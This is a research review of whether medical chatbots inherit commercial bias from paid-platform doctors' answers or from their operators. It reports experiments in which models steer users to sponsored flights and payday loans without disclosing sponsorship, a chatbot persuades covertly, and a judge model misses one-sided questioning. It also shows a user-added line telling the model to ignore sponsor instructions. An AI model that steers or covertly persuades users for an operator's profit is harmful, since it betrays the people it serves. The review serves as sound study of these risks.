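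De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by adding a small number to the screen that showed the player's previous move. In Pong, models given the number were better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings they had not trained on, but scored fewer points when they played. They also reprint results from an earlier driving study in a simulated city. A model given the car's recent positions was better at predicting human driving it had not trained on than a model without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

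The results are a warning about how developers test medical models such as ChatDoctor, whose training and test answers both came from paid platforms. If greetings and sales pitches go together on both platforms, a model that has learned to link them will score better on the test. The link becomes a fault only when the model is used elsewhere, for patients and an operator with no connection to those doctors' pay. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), an imitator that lacks some of the expert's information learns an accidental association in training and, under different conditions, steers into walls whenever the wind changes direction.

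The comparison with driving is imperfect because a car's braking changes what its camera shows a moment later, while a single medical answer usually ends the exchange. In a longer conversation, however, the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. Swamy, Choudhury and Bagnell (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, showed that a learner trained only on recordings treats its own past mistakes as though the expert had made them. With the invented numbers above, and ignoring greetings, a model that happens to make a sales pitch in its first reply has a 67% chance of making one in its second, compared with 26% if it did not. An early pitch could therefore make more pitches likely through the rest of the conversation.

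Researchers have not found a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists cases in robotics, including robots that link their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions, and notes that no fix for one case has been shown to work in another. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and attribute the failures to feedback between a model's actions and what it observes next. This evidence comes from robots and games, so fine-tuning experiments are needed to test whether a chatbot ties selling to greetings in the same way.

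### Motives behind "see a doctor"

Doctors with different motives can give identical advice. Two doctors might each be choosing between reassuring a patient and telling them to see a doctor in person. The first thinks a visit would be better for the patient by 2 points and doesn't consider blame. The second thinks a visit would be worse for the patient by 1 point, because of the expense and worry, but values protection from blame at 3 points. Both doctors therefore rate the referral 2 points above reassurance and write "see a doctor", so a model trained on their replies gets the same target from each.

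Collecting more answers may not show whether doctors refer patients to help them or to protect themselves, because the more dangerous the illness a doctor might be missing, the more a referral tends to do both. A doctor who cares only about patients and one who cares only about avoiding lawsuits will both refer a patient with chest pain and reassure one with a mild cold.

*Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies in which doctors, midwives and nurses described how complaints and lawsuits affected their work. It concluded that reasonable caution about harm may be impossible to separate from fear of the complaints that could follow. One doctor described referring patients with breast problems because, if a patient was reassured and cancer appeared six months later, "it's not going to look good in court". Others said they played safe because missing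 a serious illness would be terrible for the patient, whether or not anyone complained.

Surveys therefore give only a rough idea of the problem. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a recent survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis which estimated that about three-quarters of doctors practise defensively. That figure doesn't measure how many referrals are defensive, and it can't be used to identify which ones are.

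In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue more generally that behaviour alone cannot reveal motives. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, R (what the person wants), and a planner, p (how the person turns wants into actions). An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. The simplest example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

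A complete record of a doctor's answers would fit a doctor who wants to help patients and reasons well. It would equally fit a doctor who wants nothing and follows habit, or one who wants to harm patients but reasons so badly that they always help. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing both the doctor's wants and the reasoning that turns them into answers adds almost nothing to that length. A doctor who tries to harm patients and fails is therefore about as simple an explanation as one who tries to help and succeeds. To choose between them, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people want and how well they reason that observation alone cannot supply.

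Armstrong and Mindermann's further claim that a sensible account of someone's motives is more complex than the empty alternatives is open to dispute. They mainly show that human motives are complicated, but a complicated account could still be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. A similar argument would cast doubt on the laws of physics, since one could always replace them with a list of everything that has happened.

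Little of this dispute matters for platform doctors, because everyone already assumes that doctors are neither incompetent nor malicious. Either care or self-protection could still explain their answers, since ordinary, sensible doctors have both motives.

Researchers can separate the effect of a doctor's incentives from that of the patient's needs by changing the incentives while keeping the needs the same. Lu (2014) did this for drug sales in Beijing hospitals, presenting doctors with the same patients but randomly varying whether the patient would buy any drugs at the doctor's hospital or elsewhere. Only sales at the hospital affected the doctor's income. Where patients buy drugs doesn't affect which drugs they need, so a consistent difference in prescriptions would suggest that doctors were responding to the financial incentive.

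*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines how liability affects care, using a rule in the US military health system. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment at military facilities, but they can sue over treatment at civilian ones, and their relatives can sue in either case. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. These patients also received 22% less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The study covers hospital patients, whose doctors were more likely than most to be salaried, so the figures may not apply to online platforms.

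Comparing patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot measures defensive medicine only on average. If doctors order 100 tests for the first group and 78 for the second, liability accounts for about 22 of the 100, but no one can tell from the records which 22. Unless someone labelled the answers by incentive, a developer who wanted to delete the defensive referrals from HealthCareMagic-100k would have the same problem, and would also lack a comparison group for estimating how many there were.

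The uncertainty also weakens the case against copying. Without knowing which referrals are defensive, researchers cannot use the number of referrals in a dataset to measure the platform's influence. The mathematics shows that a model will tend to copy any defensive advice in the data, but it does not show how much of that advice the data contain.

### Averaging many doctors

One objection is that a model trained on many doctors' answers may be less flawed than any one doctor, because if each doctor makes different mistakes, the mistakes may cancel out.

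In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained models to predict the next move in games played by people on the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. They then varied the models' temperature, a setting that at 1 makes a model pick moves in proportion to their probabilities and close to 0 makes it nearly always pick the most likely move. At a very low temperature, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, better than any player they had learned from.

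Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. A weak player may make sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder gets many votes. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that low temperature was necessary in their setting, because a model that reproduces the average of its experts, without favouring the most likely choices, cannot do better than the best of them.

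Suppose 40% of doctors diagnose a complaint correctly and the other 60% divide equally among six wrong diagnoses. Each wrong diagnosis gets 10%, so a model that always gives the most common answer is right every time, although a doctor chosen at random is right only 40% of the time. But if the other 60% all give the same wrong diagnosis, the model is wrong every time.

The chess results also show the method's limits. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because stronger players' moves were less varied. For a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built artificial experts that each had only 20% of a set of invented facts right and the rest wrong. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the experts' errors were independent by design, and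 Abreu and colleagues note that people who know little about a topic often share misconceptions.

Platform incentives are likely to produce shared errors because a pay rule applies to every doctor who works under it. One doctor may mistake eczema for a fungal infection and another may do the reverse, but a reward for follow-up consultations pushes both to recommend them. Adding more doctors from the same platform would let the model estimate the 44% rate in the invented example more accurately, but would not reduce it. Template text is the extreme case, since the platform adds the same wording to every answer and a vote among the answers cannot remove it.

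Averaging can still remove a bias that only a minority of doctors have. For example, if a model would show the bias in 44% of its replies, setting it to always give the likeliest reply removes the bias, provided greetings don't affect the result. The same setting makes a habit universal if most doctors have it. How common a habit is in the data therefore matters more than how many doctors contributed.

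Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outdo its experts, which works even when many of them share a misconception. If people write mostly about what they know, more of the model's training answers on each topic come from the right expert. With two experts, the condition for beating both is that each tends to supply more of the answers on the topics where they are better. Paid platforms may meet this condition for medical knowledge, because a patient with a skin problem can choose a dermatologist. But doctors' unequal shares of the answers could also lead the model to sell more. If a sales pitch brings a doctor more consultations, the doctors who sell most will write a growing share of the answers, much like the rise from 60% to 75% in the invented example.

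## The case that the model's operator matters more than the doctors it copied

An operator can change one instruction and have a chatbot recommending a product within minutes, then keep adjusting the instruction until sales rise. The doctors whose answers went into HealthCareMagic-100k influenced ChatDoctor only through its training, and they can't change what it tells patients now. People who hold the third view therefore expect the operator's incentives to matter more than the doctors' did.

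They also argue that old platform answers are a small part of what shapes a current model. Developers train a general model on a huge range of text, then on distilled data and other written examples, and then to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Each later stage can weaken what the model learned from doctors, much as training on ChatGPT's examples apparently weakened HuatuoGPT's habit of asking questions.

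A small share of the data could still have a large influence, and outsiders cannot check how small the share is because companies rarely publish a full list of what they trained a model on. But the third view requires only that an operator can override whatever the model learned from doctors. It does not depend on the share being small, and it applies equally to a model that was never trained on platform doctors' answers.

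The quickest way for an operator to add a sales goal is through the system prompt, the text it places before every conversation, which users normally cannot see. A more lasting way is to reward the model during training for answers that lead to sales. An operator can also leave the answer unchanged and sell through the product around it, for instance by placing an ad underneath.

Operators also have their own reasons to favor brevity and defensive advice. Better answers take more computing, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) shows how an operator might profit from holding quality back. In its economic model, a company that sells both ad-free and partly ad-supported plans gives its middle plans lower quality than it would if it sold subscriptions alone, because the weaker plans make customers willing to pay more for the best one. Operators can also be blamed for bad medical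 advice, which gives them a reason to tell users to see a doctor. However, almost all the experiments are about selling.

### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not order the model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. A user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

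Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The differences between models complicate the third view. Every model received the same kind of instruction, so the gap between 28% and 83% must come mostly from how their developers trained them. A company that runs someone else's model can instruct it to sell, but how much the model does so depends partly on its earlier training.

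In another test, the user had chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and only wanted to book. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. The models gave no false facts about the flights, but on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that mentioned the alternative.

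A test with study services is closer to upselling in medicine, such as when a doctor answers a question fully and then suggests a paid follow-up. A student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote paid tutoring products when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model attempted the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a paid service in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

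### Following an instruction or seeking profit

Wu and colleagues also examined whether the models were weighing the company's profit against the user's costs. They varied the commission rate and the user's wealth, then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c_n − c_s) ÷ w + γ × r × c_s

The log-odds is the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it does not. The prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights are c_n and c_s, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor under this instruction. β measures how much the model responds to the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and γ measures how much it responds to the commission in dollars. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the extra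 cost is 14% of the wealth of a user with $5,000 and 0.35% of the wealth of a user with $200,000.

Most models responded to the user's wealth, but much less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsor by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model behaved much more like an assistant following a hint about which airlines to favour than like a salesperson paid on commission.

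*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, not that the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude steer anyone. It also points out that the cheapest flight is not always the best for the traveller. Both points are fair, but the first supports the third view, which claims only that an operator can produce this behaviour when it wants to.

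For an operator, adding an instruction to counteract a sales goal is not equivalent to deleting the goal. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less often, but few stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often in nearly every case, frequently more than 90% of the time.

### Asking for a comparison

Users cannot delete the operator's instruction, but they can add their own. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten models with publicly available weights and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model. They then added one of four requests to the user's message, each at most 30 tokens (about 20 words).

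| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

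The request for a table nearly eliminated the effect. On GPT-4o, it lowered the rate from 45% to zero, while a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer lowered it to 26%. The exact starting rates are less certain because they depend on which model judges what each answer recommended. For the same replies from the ten open models, the starting rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three judge models was used. With all three, the request for a table reduced the rate to about 1% or 2%.

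The result is less encouraging for patients than for travellers. The most effective request also told the model how to choose, which a traveller can do because they know that a cheaper flight at a suitable time is usually better. A patient who asks whether a swelling needs another scan has no similar rule to give the model. A patient could tell the model to ignore sponsors without any medical knowledge, but would first have to suspect that there are sponsors.

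Older models were also worse at dropping ads when asked. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) inserted personalised ads into chatbot answers, and some participants asked the chatbot to stop. GPT-3.5 had trouble complying, while GPT-4o detected the users' frustration and prioritised helping them.

### Whether people notice

Tests on models alone cannot show whether anyone would take their advice. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and warns that companies selling ads could use this ability.

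Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the idea directly in a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

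| How the shop promoted its sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

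The second and third rows are the best evidence for the third view. With the same models, books and screen, changing only the instruction more than doubled the share of people choosing a sponsored book. Labels barely helped. The five models also produced similar results, whereas the models in the flight test differed widely. One possible reason is that differences in training matter less when the operator's instruction is explicit. Salvi and colleagues told the models outright to persuade people, while Wu and colleagues only encouraged them to favour certain airlines.

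Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others, so the persuasion did not clearly leave people with books they valued less. But an unsuitable e-book is a small loss, and most readers can tell whether they want a book. Patients are much less able to judge whether they needed a second consultation.

An operator can also influence a choice before the chatbot recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gave simulated shoppers a choice between two products. Each product had a different strength, and both scored the same on a third feature. One model asked the shopper a question, and a second model, which was not told who the sponsor was, recommended a product based on the answer. A mild instruction that the platform benefited from one product changed none of 40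 choices. A second instruction had the first model ask whether the sponsored product's strength mattered more than the third feature, without mentioning the rival's strength. The sponsored product's share then rose from 40% to 70%. Twelve shoppers got a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none got a better one.

This is a particular concern for medical chatbots because supporters of copying doctors value the questions that doctors ask. A chatbot could question a patient attentively and still ask only about symptoms that point towards a service its operator sells. Checking the final recommendation might not reveal this. Another model reviewed 20 of the one-sided exchanges and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that were clearly poor choices. It flagged the problem only when asked separately whether the question had covered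 both products' strengths.

Who the model works for may also matter. Wadi and Ma, whose 2026 paper Li cites, varied the party that an AI shopping agent acted for and reported that the assigned role itself biased the agent towards sponsors. A label alone seems to have the opposite effect. In tests described by Columbia Business School, shopping agents picked products less often when a web page marked them "Sponsored". Models can evidently discount an advertiser's label and still favour sponsored products when their operator asks them to.

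### Harmful products

Safety training does not always prevent a model from promoting something dangerous. Wu and colleagues tested this with payday loans, which are short-term, very expensive loans that often trap borrowers in debt. The user described serious money troubles and asked for advice, and the system prompt named well-known lenders to promote when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1% of its answers, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

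Maier and colleagues found even higher rates: the lenders appeared in 958 of 1,000 answers from the ten open models and in all 200 from the two OpenAI models. They counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including answers that advised against borrowing. After reading 30 answers, they estimated that this had inflated the rate by less than 2%, but 30 answers are too few for such a precise estimate.

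They argue that asking for a comparison table would not protect people in financial distress, who can't shop around. That is plausible, but they tested the table request only on flights. Asking the model to ignore sponsors might well make it promote loans less too.

Neither team tested a medicine, a clinic or a paid consultation. A medical chatbot may have stronger safeguards than a general assistant, and recommending a doctor is usually less harmful than recommending a payday loan, though it is much harder to recognise as a sales pitch. The loan results show that many models can put a commercial instruction ahead of a vulnerable user's interests, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in health care.

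### Free health chats and paid services

Some health companies have an obvious reason to give such an instruction. Doctronic, an American company, has offered a free AI chat with the option of seeing a human doctor for $39. If one more chat in every hundred led to a visit, the company would take in an extra $390 per 1,000 chats, before paying the doctors. iCliniq's free first query served the same purpose, but a doctor had to write each reply. An AI chat costs far less to provide, so a company can offer it free to many more people.

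The offer alone does not show that the chatbot steers people toward paid visits. Some people who describe their symptoms to it do need a doctor, and a cheap visit is useful to them. To establish steering, as with doctors' referrals, one would have to know how often the chatbot would recommend a visit if the company earned nothing from it.

Ant Group, which owns both Afu and Haodf, is in a similar position on a larger scale. It stands to gain if Afu users then book paid consultations, so it has an interest in both how platform doctors write and what a chatbot recommends.

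ChatGPT earns money from outside advertisers instead. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI said at the launch in February 2026 that users could avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, although it uses the conversation to choose which ads to show. By the end of August 2026, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

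Keeping the ad separate from the answer avoids the kind of steering seen in the flight test, but the ad can still affect how people read the answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same ad at four points in or around each answer in 258 chatbot conversations. Readers tended to like an answer less when the ad was easier to notice, and they preferred ads labeled "Sponsored" to appear nearer the end. Some iCliniq answers end with an invitation to consult a specialist online, with no such label to separate the doctor's advice from the website's promotion.

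A rule about advertisers would also miss much of the problem in health care. An operator could keep every outside ad away from medical questions and still recommend its own doctors, and many users would take the recommendation as medical advice.

### Telling an instruction from a habit

The simplest argument that the operator matters more is practical, since its influence is easier to remove than the doctors' influence. An operator can read an instruction telling the model to sell, delete it and check that the selling has stopped. A habit learned from thousands of doctors is spread across the model's internal numbers, so there is no line to delete. However, only the operator can remove its instruction, and it may not want to.

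It also suggests an experiment. A researcher could fine-tune the same general model twice, once on paid platforms' answers and once on salaried doctors' answers to similar questions, then run both versions with and without a sales instruction. The invented results below reuse the rates of 44% and 5% from the earlier example:

| Share of answers with a sales pitch | No sales instruction | Sales instruction |
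|---|---|---|
| Trained on salaried doctors' answers | 5% | 60% |
| Trained on platform answers | 44% | 75% |

Here the platform's answers add 39 percentage points without an instruction but only 15 with one. The instruction adds 55 points to the model trained without the platform's answers and 31 to the model trained on them. Results like these would support the third view for any operator that wanted to sell. But an operator with nothing to sell would still have a model that pitched in 44% of its answers. The flight and bookshop experiments compare different instructions, but they do not isolate the effect of doctors' answers in the training data.

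The tests available for a model already in use depend on how much access the tester has. Anyone can download the weights of some medical models and run them without a system prompt. If such a model still makes sales pitches, an instruction in the prompt cannot be the cause. But the operator could still have caused them by rewarding sales during training, which also changes the weights. Comparing versions saved before and after each stage of training would show at which stage the sales pitches began.

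People who can only chat with the model have to rely on weaker clues. If the chatbot invites them to consult an unnamed specialist online but its operator offers no such service, the invitation probably comes from the training data. If it recommends the operator's own doctors at the current price, that suggests the operator's influence. Users could also send the same questions every week and see whether the answers change when the operator changes its prices, although the operator might update the model at the same time.

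Comparing free and paid plans could also help. If both plans use the same model but the chatbot recommends more paid services to free users than to subscribers who ask the same questions, the doctors' answers it was trained on are unlikely to be the reason. These clues are least useful when the operator also owns the consultation platform, because a habit copied from its doctors and an instruction to promote them could produce the same sentence.

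## Do platform payments make doctors' answers worse?

Whether payment makes doctors' answers worse depends on what the payment rewards. In the best comparison available, Chinese doctors who earned a fee for each online consultation gave better answers than doctors on public hospitals' cheaper websites. Ratings have mixed effects because patients give higher ratings for quick, full replies but also for antibiotics they don't need. The clearest signs of harm come from companies that make money only if someone prescribes a treatment.

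A doctor who charges 40 yuan per question earns the same for recommending rest as for recommending surgery, but can earn more by answering faster. If patients choose doctors by their star ratings, the doctor also has a reason to please each patient. A company that profits from a treatment has a direct interest in the advice, because it loses a sale when a patient is advised against the treatment.

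### Haodf compared with public hospitals

For *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2024), Song, Gong and colleagues sent standardized patients to 594 doctors in six Chinese provincial capitals in the summer of 2022. A standardized patient is a trained actor who presents the same scripted case to many doctors so that researchers can compare their care. The ten actors were non-medical college students with a week of training. Five reported hives and five asked about a child with diarrhoea who was not present, and no doctor voiced any suspicion that they were acting.

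About half of the doctors answered on Haodf and the rest on websites run by public hospitals. The Haodf doctors also worked at large public hospitals, so both groups worked in similar places. The hospital websites followed government price guidance, and some charged nothing. On Haodf, doctors set their own prices and, according to Song and colleagues, kept the whole fee.

| | Public hospitals' websites | Haodf |
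|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 75.4% | 91.8% |
| Appropriate prescription | 12.0% | 33.6% |
| Advice on lifestyle | 73.1% | 92.5% |
| Recommended questions asked (median) | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| Length of all the doctor's replies (median) | 109 words | 160 words |
| Wait for the first reply (median) | 68 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Price (median) | 10 yuan | 42 yuan |

The prescribing figures are low partly because the standard was strict. A prescription counted as appropriate only if the doctor named a suitable second-line drug (one used when the usual first choice has failed) and gave the dose and duration.

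Song and colleagues found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.85 times as high on Haodf as on the public websites, after adjusting for the illness, the region, the type of hospital, the doctor's sex and rank, and the time of the visit. Before adjustment, the odds were about 11 to 1 on Haodf and 3 to 1 on the public websites.

These results are evidence against the simple view that payment harms quality. Although a flat fee gives doctors a reason to answer briefly and move on to the next patient, Haodf's doctors wrote about 50% more than the others. They also asked more questions and gave more lifestyle advice, neither of which raised the fee. Song and colleagues suggest that the fees and public reviews encouraged effort, while the low prices on public websites gave doctors little reason to make one.

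The realistic alternative to a paid answer may therefore be one from a busy hospital doctor who gets almost nothing for writing it, rather than one from a doctor with no competing interests. A developer who replaced Haodf's conversations with those from public hospitals' websites would probably get shorter, less complete answers to train on.

However, the study can't show that the fee caused the difference, because the platforms differ in much more than pay. Haodf's patients choose their doctor, while the public websites assign one. Haodf displays reviews and has been developing its service for longer. It gives doctors up to a week to reply, whereas most of the public websites set a limit of 24 or 48 hours. Doctors who sign up for Haodf may also enjoy writing to patients more than other doctors do. Isolating the effect of pay would take an experiment like Lu's in Beijing that changed only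 the fee.

The study also did not measure upselling. A doctor could diagnose hives correctly, prescribe the right drug and still push the patient towards an unnecessary second consultation. The actors also had scripted instructions to press for a diagnosis, a prescription and lifestyle advice if the doctor had not offered them. Real patients may be less persistent and get less complete answers.

A more serious problem is that the percentages leave out nearly half of the consultations. Song and colleagues analysed only the 321 in which the doctor gave a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral. Their sampling plan covered 300 doctors on public websites and 294 on Haodf, so the analysis included 58% of the public group and 50% of the Haodf group. If every omitted consultation counts as a failure to diagnose, the rates of correct diagnosis fall to 44% on the public websites and 46% on Haodf,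 and the gap almost disappears. Haodf still leads in prescribing, 17% to 7%.

The lower figures are more useful to a patient choosing a website, since a doctor who never gives an opinion has not helped. For a developer, the original figures are more accurate, because a doctor who never replies leaves no answer for a model to copy. But the original figures are still too high if some of the omitted doctors replied without reaching a conclusion, because those replies would enter a scraped dataset along with the good ones.

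The results also vary somewhat by illness. When Song and colleagues analysed the two cases separately, the differences in prescribing for diarrhoea and in length for hives were no longer statistically significant. Research on ordinary clinics also has not settled which sector is better. Song and colleagues cite two reviews, of 80 and 102 studies, that reached opposite conclusions.

### Why doctors write short answers

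Short answers tend to be worse. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the relationship between consultation length and quality of tele-dermatology E-consults*, used a similar script about hives in 87 consultations with public-hospital doctors in Beijing and Hangzhou. The doctors' replies totaled between 6 and 458 Chinese characters per consultation.

| | 75 characters or fewer | More than 75 characters |
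|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 61% | 98% |
| Appropriate prescription | 6% | 35% |
| Advice on lifestyle | 45% | 87% |
| Satisfied patient | 39% | 89% |

The contrast probably exaggerates the importance of length. Gong and colleagues chose the cutoff after noticing that every doctor who wrote more than 78 characters had made the right diagnosis. The link also follows partly from the definitions, because a prescription counted as appropriate only if it included a drug, a dose and a duration, which take space to write. A longer answer is a sign that the doctor covered more, but making doctors write more would not necessarily make them better at diagnosis.

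The doctors asked an average of only 10.84% of the 23 questions that Chinese guidelines recommend, or two to three questions each. Three-quarters of them asked for a photograph, and 84% of all the doctors diagnosed hives correctly, so a photograph may often have been enough. Still, the low rate is a problem for people who want AI to copy doctors because they value the questions doctors ask. Even on Haodf, the typical doctor in the study by Song and colleagues asked less than a third of the recommended questions.

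Some of the brevity came from the platforms' rules. Gong and colleagues found that 10 of the 13 hospital platforms they examined restricted the exchange between doctor and patient. One limited doctors to three replies and 300 words, and two required the consultation to finish within 24 hours. A model trained on answers from such a platform could learn to be brief even though the hospital had no commercial reason to want short answers.

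Unpaid doctors write short answers too. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from Reddit, where doctors reply as volunteers, and compared the doctors' answers with ChatGPT's. The doctors' answers were much shorter. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to a summary in *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. The volunteers were probably real doctors, since users of Reddit's AskDocs forum must send their credentials to the moderators to get a "Physician" label, according to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*.

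Pay can't be the only reason the doctors' answers are short, then, and lack of time is an obvious alternative. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants. It also coded the wording of the answers and found that the doctors' answers seemed more hurried and less structured than the chatbot's. Professional habit may matter as well. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that doctors often opened with a series of questions, while chatbots immediately gave long lists of possible explanations. That study did not check whether the chatbots' extra detail was correct, so the shorter replies were not necessarily worse.

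### What patients reward

Ratings are an indirect form of payment, and some American health systems use them to set doctors' bonuses. If patients rate a doctor more highly for giving them what they asked for, the doctor has a financial reason to agree to their requests.

Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a good test because patients often want them but rarely need them. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits at Included Health, an American telemedicine company. The patients were adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, and the study excluded anyone with another diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic.

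| | Antibiotic | Another drug only | No prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated visits | 7,074 | 29,654 | 10,967 |
| Five stars | 97.7% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| One star | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Average length of visit | 9.3 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

After adjustment for the diagnosis and other differences between visits, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high when doctors prescribed an antibiotic as when they prescribed nothing. When they prescribed another drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, the odds were 1.55 times as high as with no prescription.

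Out of 1,000 patients who got no prescription, about 76 would give fewer than five stars, compared with 23 out of 1,000 who got an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues question whether this gap matters, since more than 92% of patients without a prescription still gave five stars. A doctor might reasonably disagree, because where nearly everyone has an almost perfect average, those few low ratings could decide how a doctor compares with colleagues.

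Yet doctors at Included Health prescribed antibiotics in only 14.8% of the rated visits. Their rate was almost 75% lower than published telehealth rates for upper respiratory infections, and 50% lower for bronchitis. All of them had taken a course on when antibiotics are appropriate, which used role play to show how to explain a refusal. The study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't establish how much the course helped, but it does show that a company's doctors can prescribe antibiotics infrequently and still get very high ratings.

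Other telemedicine services prescribed antibiotics far more freely. At one, 67% of visits for respiratory infections between 2013 and 2016 ended with an antibiotic, according to a study described in I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018). That study covered respiratory infections in general, a few of which do need antibiotics, but this probably explains at most part of the difference.

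Martinez and colleagues (2018) had found that telemedicine patients with respiratory infections gave higher ratings after receiving antibiotics, and the link was stronger than at Included Health. Kambam and colleagues think the training may have weakened the link at Included Health, because a patient who understands a refusal is less likely to resent it. They also offer other explanations, including that their study covered only two conditions, neither of which ever calls for antibiotics, so patients may have been less likely to expect them.

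*Physician Gender and Its Association With Patient Satisfaction and Visit Length* (Martinez and Rothberg, 2022) analyzed 102,664 visits for all kinds of complaints on the American Well platform between 2016 and 2018. About 77% ended with a prescription, which was the strongest predictor of a five-star rating and was associated with 3.5 times the odds of one. But the researchers had no record of the diagnoses, so they couldn't tell whether the prescriptions were appropriate. Many presumably were, and some patients may have given high ratings because they got the right drug.

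Patients who gave five stars after their first visit also had 1.4 times the odds of using the service again. This doesn't prove that the prescription brought them back, but it gives a telemedicine company a reason to care about ratings even if it never links them to doctors' pay.

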